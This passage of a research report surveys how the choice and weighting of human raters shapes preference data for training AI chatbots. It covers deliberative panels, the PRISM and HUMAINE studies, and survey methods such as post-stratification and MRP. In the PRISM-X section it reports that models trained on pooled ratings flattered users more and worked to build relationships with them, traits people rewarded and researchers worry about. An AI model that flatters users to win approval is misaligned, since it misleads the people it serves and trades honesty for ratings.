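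Judgments about AI may also go out of date quickly. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. This 11.6-point drop is larger than the effect of either event, which raised the share by 4.6 points in 2023 and 9.0 points in 2025. Some of the drop may come from differences in who took part.

### The Habermas Machine

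The Community Forums asked people to judge proposals. In a Google DeepMind experiment, participants judged texts that a language model had written about contested questions, which is much closer to rating AI answers. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and call their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

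Groups of about five people deliberate on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another directly. Each person writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system puts forward the drafts that do best in a simulated election. Members then rank these drafts themselves and critique the winner, and the system uses their critiques to produce revised statements for another vote.

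In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after they used the machine, but did not change in a comparison group of 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

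Most participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues came from a crowdwork platform. For a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, however, the Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people by stratified random selection, matching the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. On five of these, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. Agreement that the UK should try to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and two of the five shifts were statistically much clearer than the rest.

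The assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase. Members could learn only from the arguments in the machine's statements. The system does not check facts, so those statements could repeat errors in the opinions they were based on. The shifts in members' views therefore show what people think after reading a compromise, which may differ from what they would think if they were better informed.

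The experiment also suggests a different way to use raters. An ordinary reward model favours whichever answer the majority prefers, while the Habermas Machine lets people who would lose the vote change the text. In the groups from the crowdwork platform, people in the minority made up 29% of their group on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

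### Collective Constitutional AI

Some developers train a model with a constitution, a list of principles that an AI system applies when it judges answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to help write one. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements online about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, or about 38 each.

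The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles. They trained one model on these and compared it with one trained on principles from Anthropic. The publicly informed model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model would refuse. The comparison can't separate the public's influence from the researchers' choices in turning votes into principles.

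This was not deliberation by the standards of Deliberative Polling. Participants could vote on a statement or add one of their own, but they could not reply to one another. They received no briefing and had no experts to question. Their votes recorded opinions they already held, perhaps slightly changed by reading others' statements.

Unlike participants in Meta's forums, participants in this project wrote the proposals themselves. The project also made more use of public input than the forums did, since the votes helped determine how a model was trained.

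### AI agents as delegates

Deliberation takes up a lot of people's time, so some researchers have tried having AI agents do it for them. In an experiment by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 746 Americans from Prolific divided a budget among four priorities on topics in AI safety. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Each participant tried three methods and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

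| Method | What the participant did | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agent as delegate | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which set the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having a delegate more than leaving the decision to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and the ratings in the table give 53%. No method involved a discussion among several humans, so the experiment can't show how delegates compare with a real assembly. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an imagined discussion with other people to sending an agent.

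Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a delegate's debate. Some of this change may be inconsistency, because no group answered the same questions twice without a discussion or debate in between.

The researchers also ran 5,947 debates in which AI personas replaced the people being represented. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its persona had told it to write long messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in figures. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. A standard produced this way would favour people who know how to instruct an agent, and a lottery among the people represented would not correct that.

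In another 1,000 simulated debates, agents drafted policy statements instead of budgets, and every debate ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to create real conflict. Pew's digital twins similarly exaggerated agreement within groups. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

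### Whether considered judgment is the better standard

The argument for using mini-publics as raters is that people making quick choices often pick an answer without a settled view, or without knowing facts they would consider important. After they hear both sides and question experts, their choices should match their own values more closely. If a reference standard is meant to express what people value, it should therefore record what they think after deliberating.

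A rater can notice that an answer on assisted dying omits the safeguards in existing laws only if they know about those safeguards. A rater who has been briefed can mark the answer down for the omission, whatever their own view of the law. Raters who have heard the other side's best case may also be less inclined to reward a one-sided answer. The forums don't provide evidence on either effect, because participants voted on policy and did not rate answers.

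The argument is weaker when people disagree only about values. Deliberation can clear up misunderstandings about how assisted dying works, but it can't settle how much weight to give a patient's right to decide. On a question like that, a briefed panel may end up as divided as the public, in which case the developer will have gained little for the cost.

#### A panel that has learned no longer resembles the public

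The lottery and quotas make the panel resemble the population, but the briefing partly reverses this, because most chatbot users have not spent a weekend with experts. If the public is evenly split between answers A and B but 60% of a panel prefers A after deliberating, a developer who uses the panel's ratings will train the model toward A, which the public does not prefer to B. In the 2023 forum, even the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose by almost 12 points between the two surveys.

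Defenders of mini-publics reply that the panel is supposed to show what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn, since a poll can already show what people think now. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the target population. A developer who wants users to be satisfied with an answer as they read it should ask people who know what users know. A developer who wants users to still approve of the answer after looking into the subject has a reason to ask a briefed panel. The before-and-after design at least lets the developer compare the two results.

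#### Briefings can steer

Whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence the result, possibly without meaning to. Participants in all ten national samples of Meta's three forums became more positive about AI's impact on their lives, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. They may have learned about real benefits, but Meta organised the forums and sells AI products, so a consistent shift in its favour deserves some suspicion.

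The results on AI glasses make deliberate steering seem less likely. Participants became more hostile to glasses that record without being prompted and to having no rules for public use. Neither change obviously helps a company that sells such glasses. The advisory committee and the competing experts also offer some protection against steering. A better test would be to take two similar panels and give each a briefing written by a different side. If both panels ended up with similar views, the choice of author would matter little.

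Organisers also choose the questions, and a balanced briefing cannot make up for a proposal they leave out. Letting participants write proposals, as in Collective Constitutional AI, would help.

#### Panels are small

With 40 members, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 15 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is about 7. Discussion increases it further, because people who talk to one another influence one another. If groups have m members and their answers have a correlation of r within groups, the effective sample size is

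n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For 200 people in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the effective sample size is about 143, which raises the margin of error to about 8 points. If all 200 heard the same unusually persuasive expert, the error could be larger, and only a second panel with different experts would reveal it.

Defenders can reply that large pools are often no more accurate. The pool of 10,000 crowdworkers in the earlier example was only as accurate as a random sample of 38, so a panel of 40 would match it. This comparison holds only if the panel's volunteers resemble the people who refused, and organisers can't assume that when only 2% to 5% of people accept.

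A more serious limit is the number of questions a panel can handle. The Habermas Machine's assembly covered nine questions in three hours, and Meta's first forum on AI covered 38 proposals in a weekend. A reward model needs thousands of ratings on many topics, too many for any panel to consider with the same care. A developer could instead have a panel write principles for an AI judge to apply to individual answers. But the panel would then have no direct say in how the judge interprets a principle such as "be fair to both sides" when it compares two answers on assisted dying.

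## How far ratings of AI answers change with the raters

How a developer recruits raters matters only if other people would have judged the answers differently. The comparison of Ipsos and Prolific samples found large differences in attitudes to AI, but its participants didn't rate any AI answers. Other projects have collected ratings of AI answers from varied groups of people and recorded who each rater was.

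### The PRISM conversations

The 1,500 people in PRISM rated answers from 21 language models over 8,011 conversations (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). An earlier dataset, DICES, had recorded several people's safety judgments of each conversation, along with the raters' demographics. PRISM covered preferences in general and sought out controversial topics.

Kirk and colleagues recruited all the participants from Prolific in late 2023. The UK and US samples had 300 people each and used quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but both still differed from recent census figures, and the researchers corrected only part of the difference. In other countries, they ran 33 separate national studies so that Prolific's many European members would not dominate the sample. The full sample still has too many white, Western and educated people.

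The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them, and two on a subject that divides people in their community or country. Participants wrote their own questions. Up to four models replied, in about 50 words each, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings reflect their own standards.

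With this design, groups might rate models differently just because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the questions into 22 topics and tested whether a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region predicted the topic. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But people of different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same thing, they disagreed about the answers.

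#### Which models people preferred

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

These are some of the largest shifts among many comparisons, so chance probably accounts for part of them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 from the whole sample, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to tell apart, so a regional group of similar size would show some large shifts even if its members had the same tastes as everyone else.

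Ratings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Participants marked down answers that refused to engage and, to a lesser degree, those with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions."

Kirk and colleagues also used the same method to rank models from Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and Zephyr did significantly better. The difference in raters may explain only some of the gap, because Arena's visitors also ask more about programming and PRISM kept answers short.

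#### Choosing a model for other people

A developer chooses one model, or one direction of training, for everyone. To see who gains and loses from that choice, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group from the UK or US sample, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated that model. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

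Small groups of raters were more likely than large ones to pick a model that the rest of the sample liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US data, a model chosen by 100 random people was at least as likely as one chosen by 100 men to reach any given level of satisfaction across the whole sample.

Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample than random groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. One possible reason is that people who agree with one another pick their favourite more reliably. If most of the sample shares that favourite, the average rises even though a minority loses.

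An average can hide a large loss in this way. In an invented example, 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another:

| | Majority group's rating | Minority group's rating | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 80 | 50 | 71.0 |
| Model N | 74 | 70 | 72.8 |

Raters from the majority group alone would choose M. Choosing M over N would lower the average rating across all users by only 1.8 points, but it would lower the minority's rating by 20 points.

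A better sample would not have satisfied everyone either. The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers.

### Differences by age, politics and ethnicity

PRISM's national and regional groups were too small for firm conclusions about most of them. Prolific's model ranking, HUMAINE, has far more raters but covers only the UK and the US. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 Prolific members compared 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

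Participants were recruited for 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political allegiance. Each participant picked a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to two unnamed models at once. They then chose the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

A participant might be young, Hispanic and a Democrat, and any of these could explain a preference. Petrova and colleagues therefore estimated one overall score for each model and separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. If young people like a model and many young raters are Democrats, this method attributes the preference to age. Because the method adds the adjustments together, it would miss a preference found only among, for example, older Black conservatives.

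Ratings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance or small differences in taste could move them several places. But chance should affect all three attributes about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why the differences were so much larger for age.

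Even the top-ranked model differed between groups of raters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, however, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 or over and tenth among Britons of that age.

Political allegiance might have mattered more if people had talked about politics. An AI system classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. Raters declared a tie 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, probably because few conversations raised such issues. HUMAINE is therefore good evidence about everyday use but weak evidence about questions such as assisted dying.

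### When the answers are too similar

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If those answers all lean the same way, people who want something else can't show it, and groups will look more alike than they are. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with grief might want comfort that draws on their faith. If every answer is secular, their choice will reflect a preference about length or tone instead.

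In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly from Meta, tested how often this happens. YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with national samples matched on age, gender, education and region, as well as race in the US. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Two of the answers reflected opposing values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

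The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but many people leaned clearly toward each combination of values. Someone's country was therefore a poor guide to which answers they wanted.

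The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than people did. Almost all their English answers were on the secular, self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases. Telling a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

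The researchers then used PRISM's questions to train models toward each set of values. To keep the raters constant, they had an AI judge pick whichever answer better fitted the target. Here are the results for a small Llama model trained by one common method. The figures show how often the trained model beat the original on the target value, so 50% means no effect:

| Target value | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers, from one model |
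|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 62% | 81% |

Even a rater who consistently favoured traditional answers would therefore have had little influence by rating PRISM's original answers. Recruiting a perfect random sample of the public doesn't solve this problem if all the answers come from models that tend to respond in similar ways.

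Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English. Its raters were 3,603 people hired through a data-labelling platform, not the 15,000 people from YouGov's samples. The team had asked for raters who matched each country's users of generative AI, but the group they got was far from matching, so they also built smaller subsets, 2,215 people in all, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. All raters needed some English, even in Brazil and Italy. The ready-made questions avoided politics, but raters could raise it in their own questions.

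### Agreement with a developer's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested whether raters agreed with the company's existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 questions on which people's values differ. They did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document.

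People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about whether a chatbot should produce political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate support for the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore be between the participants and the earlier raters whose preferences trained the model. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Because the figure is an average, some groups could have agreed much less.

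OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company had the final say on the kind of question where the public disagreed with it.

#### What people wanted from an answer

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the preferences. The original participants had also rated criteria for what an answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The researchers combined these into a score for any new answer. They then recruited 982 people, 685 earlier participants and 297 new ones, to rank new answers to 140 of the questions.

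In comparisons of two answers, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The result was similar for new and returning participants, so the criteria reflected more than the personal tastes of the people who wrote them. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged everyone's rankings for each question, the score predicted about 75% of the comparisons, because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals.

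### Models trained on one group's ratings

A language model learns from thousands of ratings at once, so differences between raters might disappear in training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training separate copies of a model on different groups' ratings.

Researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the questions concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so many were unpleasant. Each answer had about three raters on average, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating.

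Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than differences in the scores themselves, because they come from a kind of regression that normally measures odds.

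Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had another AI model score the results. The models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.6 points.

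The direction of these differences makes sense if stricter raters train a model to meet a higher standard. Women rated the same answers as more toxic, so a model has to be milder to satisfy them. But the results don't show that women's or liberals' ratings produce better models. The AI model that scored the results agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and its scoring of emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

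How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They compared five ways of dealing with disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 points |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

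Using every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than following the majority, over twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Having more data may have helped, but it can't fully explain the difference, because averaging did nearly as well with one figure per answer. An average moves toward the minority's view, which a majority vote discards. A developer who recruits a varied group but keeps only the majority's choice therefore loses some of the benefit.

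#### Training on a person's own ratings

If people differ so much, a model trained on one person's ratings should suit that person better than a model trained on everyone's. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested this by inviting PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 returned. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one given a description of the person, one trained on all of PRISM's ratings pooled, and one trained on the same pooled ratings but also adapted to that person's own.

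People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two. But the model that adapted to the individual did only slightly better than the one trained on the pooled ratings.

This could mean that most people share much of what models learn to satisfy through training. Both trained models flattered users more, did more to build a relationship with them and wrote longer answers. People in the experiment rewarded these traits, though Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. Different raters might not have changed these traits.

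The small margin is weaker evidence that people want the same thing on contested questions. Half of PRISM's participants had made at most 19 comparisons, which is very few for learning someone's values. The pooled model could also adapt indirectly, because people's phrasing of a question often shows what kind of answer they want. The pool was also unusually diverse, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns only from people unlike its users.

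### Why small group differences can decide a result

Demographics usually predict individual ratings poorly. In the PluriHarms data, for example, raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores. Ali and colleagues also found much disagreement within groups. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups.

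Raters' backgrounds can affect which answer the majority prefers even when they barely help predict one person's choice. Suppose two groups each make up half of the population, and 55% of one and 45% of the other prefer answer A on assisted dying. The population is evenly split, but the two groups have opposite majorities. Guessing each person's choice from their group would be right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, and group membership explains just 1% of the variation in choices.

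Now suppose that 80% of a developer's raters come from the group that favours A. The recorded share for A is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%, or 53%. If the same group supplied only 20% of the raters, the share would be 47%, and the majority would no longer favour A, even though group membership explains almost nothing about individual raters' choices.

If d is the gap between the groups, written as a fraction, and s is the first group's share of the raters, then for two equal groups in an evenly split population

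share of variation explained = d²

error in the result = d × (s − 0.5)

The gap counts in full toward the error but is squared in the variation explained, which makes a small gap look negligible:

| Gap between the groups | Variation explained | Correct guesses about individuals | Error if one group supplies 80% of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 55% | 3 points |
| 20 points | 4% | 60% | 6 points |
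| 40 points | 16% | 70% | 12 points |

Recruiting more raters in the same way would not reduce this error. The error matters much less when there is a clear majority. If 75% of one group and 65% of the other prefer A, the true figure is 70%, and the skewed pool gives 73%. A still wins easily, though the gap between the two answers' reward scores would rise from 0.85 to 0.99.

The error disappears if the pool has the right share of each group, no matter how much the groups' ratings differ. But most of the raters in these studies were volunteers from Prolific, YouGov or a labelling platform, so the comparisons can't show how volunteers differ from everyone else.

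### Which judgments depend on the raters

Almost everyone wants answers to be accurate, well written and helpful. When PRISM's participants rated the importance of such qualities out of 100, the averages were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations between 14 and 16. Their ratings of how important it was for an AI system to reflect their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. By Meng's formula, the error from a skewed pool is proportional to the standard deviation, so the same skew would cause an error about 1.7 times as large on the question about values as on the questions about those qualities.

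On some contested topics, people agree about what form an answer should take. One question in the study by Hitzig and colleagues was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted the answer to include arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and on average they opposed a one-sided answer. If the same holds for assisted dying, most pools would reject an answer that argues for only one side.

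The choice of raters matters more when the answers are balanced and differ only in emphasis, as A and B do in the assisted-dying example. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted only the advantages, without moral or religious commentary. Others wanted the answer to discuss patriarchal power or explain the Islamic context. No answer could satisfy all of them, so the result depends on how many people in the pool hold each preference.

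The choice of raters affects judgments of harm most in borderline cases. Nearly any group would call a plan for stalking someone harmful. But a pool of men might judge a mildly insulting joke about women acceptable while a pool of women judges it harmful, because a small difference in strictness is enough to change the rating.

Younger and older Americans ranked different models first in HUMAINE, even though its conversations were mostly about uncontroversial subjects. People can agree on the facts of a recipe or a medical condition and still prefer different ways of explaining them. A developer who seeks representative raters only for political questions could therefore end up with a chatbot that suits younger people better than older people.

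## Correcting a skewed pool by weighting or by lottery

A developer who already has ratings from a skewed pool doesn't have to throw them away. The developer can weight the ratings, as survey organisers weight answers. The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer sorts the raters into groups, works out the average answer in each group, and combines these averages using the groups' shares of the population instead of their shares of the pool:

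estimate = sum over all groups of (share of the population × average answer in the pool)

Suppose graduates make up 80% of a pool but 35% of the population, and 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates in the pool prefer answer A to answer B on a question about assisted dying. The raw share preferring A is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. The weighted share is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 40%, or 47%, so the majority now prefers B. A reward model fitted to the raw ratings would score A 0.24 higher than B, while one fitted to the weighted ratings would score B 0.12 higher than A.

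The developer gets the same result by weighting each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. A graduate then counts as 0.35/0.80, or 0.44, of a person, and a non-graduate as 0.65/0.20, or 3.25, people.

The weighted figure is right only if the non-graduates in the pool answer like those outside it. Suppose only 30% of non-graduates outside the pool prefer A. Since the pool is a tiny part of the population, the true figure is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 30%, or 40.5%. The raw figure was 15.5 points too high, and weighting removes 9 of those points. The other 6.5 remain because the non-graduates who joined the pool are unusual, and weighting gives their views more influence. A quota sample from the same platform would have the same 6.5-point error. Like quotas, weighting can even move an estimate further from the truth if the people it counts more heavily are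 unusual enough.

### The cost of large weights

A weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on a few people. The effective number of raters, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. If the pool in the example has 1,000 raters, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,266, so the weighted pool is as precise as 441 raters who count equally. The margin of error on an evenly divided question grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 5.

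Losing more than half the effective sample is worthwhile when weighting removes 9 points of error, but not when education has no effect on the answer, because weighting then removes no error.

With weighting, the effective number of raters falls quickly as a group becomes rarer in the pool. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters were non-graduates, each would have a weight of 32.5 and the effective number would fall to 47. One non-graduate switching from A to B would move the result by more than three percentage points.

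If the pool has no non-graduates, weighting cannot correct it, because their weight would be 65% divided by zero. The developer can recruit some or state that the result covers only graduates. The developer could also merge the missing group with a similar one, but that means assuming that the two groups answer alike, which is what the developer needed to find out.

### Adjusting for many attributes

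In practice a developer will want to adjust for several attributes, and the combinations of those attributes soon outnumber the raters. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, lists three methods that statisticians use.

Raking needs only the population totals for each attribute. The developer adjusts the weights to match the population on education, then on age, which slightly upsets the match on education, and repeats both steps until the weighted pool matches on both. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person was to join the pool and weights people by the inverse, so someone from a group half as likely to join counts twice as much. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in each subgroup, then combines the estimates.

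According to the course, machine-learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative raters. One reason is that they have thousands of items, each rated by about three people, whereas a survey usually puts the same questions to everyone. If 20% of a pool are non-graduates and three raters are drawn at random for each item, 51% of the items will have no non-graduate rater, and no weights can make the ratings of those items representative. This is less of a problem for a reward model, which learns from many items and can apply what non-graduates preferred on similar items.

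#### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

*Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes MRP in two steps. The researcher first fits a regression that predicts people's answers from attributes such as age and education, then averages the predictions over the population using a census table of how many people have each combination of attributes.

The word "multilevel" refers to the way the regression treats small groups. In simplified form, its estimate for one combination of attributes, called a cell, is

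cell estimate = (n × average of the cell's raters + k × prediction from their attributes) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, and k is large if cells usually stay close to the prediction. Suppose k is 20 and the prediction is that 50% of young non-graduates prefer A. If the pool has four young non-graduates and all four prefer A, the estimate is (4 × 100% + 20 × 50%)/24, or 58%. Ordinary post-stratification would use 100%. If the pool has 400 and 70% of them prefer A, the estimate is 69%, because with that many raters it depends mostly on their own answers.

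Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can estimate answers for a group that has no raters in the pool. If the pool has young graduates and older non-graduates but no young non-graduates, the regression predicts the missing group's answers from the separate effects of age and education. This works as long as education has the same effect at every age. If the pool has no non-graduates of any age, the data can't show how education affects answers, and MRP has to assume that non-graduates answer as graduates do.

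#### The Xbox poll

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used MRP to correct a daily opt-in poll run on the Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. According to Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, a blog post by one of the researchers, the poll received over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women. If half of all voters are women, a woman's response has to count about 13 times as much as a man's. After the adjustment, the estimates were in line with those of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

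The poll's size helped, because 7% of 750,000 responses is still more than 50,000. A pool of 1,000 raters with the same imbalance would have 70 women, too few to divide by age and education. Pollsters also know a lot about what predicts a vote, especially party allegiance.

Adjusting for party changed even the trend. Most polls that year showed large swings around the first presidential debate. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party as well as demographics, they found that little of the movement came from changes of opinion and much of it came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, also found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote.

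A developer who compares this month's ratings with last month's could make the same mistake, and think that people now prefer a new style of answer when the difference comes from a change of raters. For preferences between AI answers, nobody has established which attribute of the raters would serve the same purpose as party allegiance.

Petrova and colleagues used a closely related method for HUMAINE, Prolific's ranking of AI models. They recruited similar numbers of raters for each of their 22 groups, which gave between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, so small minorities were heavily overrepresented. Their model drew each group's scores toward the overall score, as MRP does, and they then combined the groups according to US and UK census data.

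This removes the imbalance the researchers created on purpose, but not the differences between people on Prolific and people with the same background who never joined. MRP relies on ignorability, as quotas and matching do, and *Post-stratified importance sampling* calls that assumption non-testable. The Ipsos and Prolific samples still disagreed on most questions after weighting, which is a reason to doubt the assumption for attitudes to AI.

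### Copying labels from under-represented raters

Once the developer has calculated weights, the training process has to use them. One simple method is to copy the labels of under-represented raters until the groups have the right shares. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*.

They started with 3,000 tweets, each judged offensive or not by 12 people, and used these judgments to simulate a population of half lenient and half strict raters. Lenient raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive, and strict raters were more likely by the same amount. A balanced dataset had labels from six lenient and six strict raters for every tweet, while a skewed one had labels from six lenient and three strict raters.

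In the skewed data, lenient raters make up two-thirds of the pool but half the population, so they get a weight of 0.75. Strict raters get a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so the researchers added one copy of every strict label. This brought each tweet back to 12 labels, but the copies add no information. By the formula for effective raters, the 12 labels are equivalent to 8 effective raters, fewer than the 9 in the skewed data.

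Weights are rarely whole numbers. In the example about education, a non-graduate should count 7.4 times as much as a graduate, which rounds to seven copies of each non-graduate's label. Non-graduates would then supply 64% of the data instead of 65%. The developer can avoid rounding by building the weights into the training calculation.

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original raters who had called it offensive. Training on skewed labels made the probabilities less accurate, and the error grew with the gap between lenient and strict raters. Training on the data with copies gave probabilities about as accurate as training on the balanced data.

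Yet the models' yes-or-no verdicts were about equally good whichever labels they had learned from, so a developer who checked only the verdicts would have missed the skew. The same could happen with a reward model, which also has to learn how strong raters' preferences are.

Copying did not help with hate speech, which the raters rarely found in the tweets, but it improved the probabilities for borderline tweets, which 40% to 60% of the original raters considered hateful.

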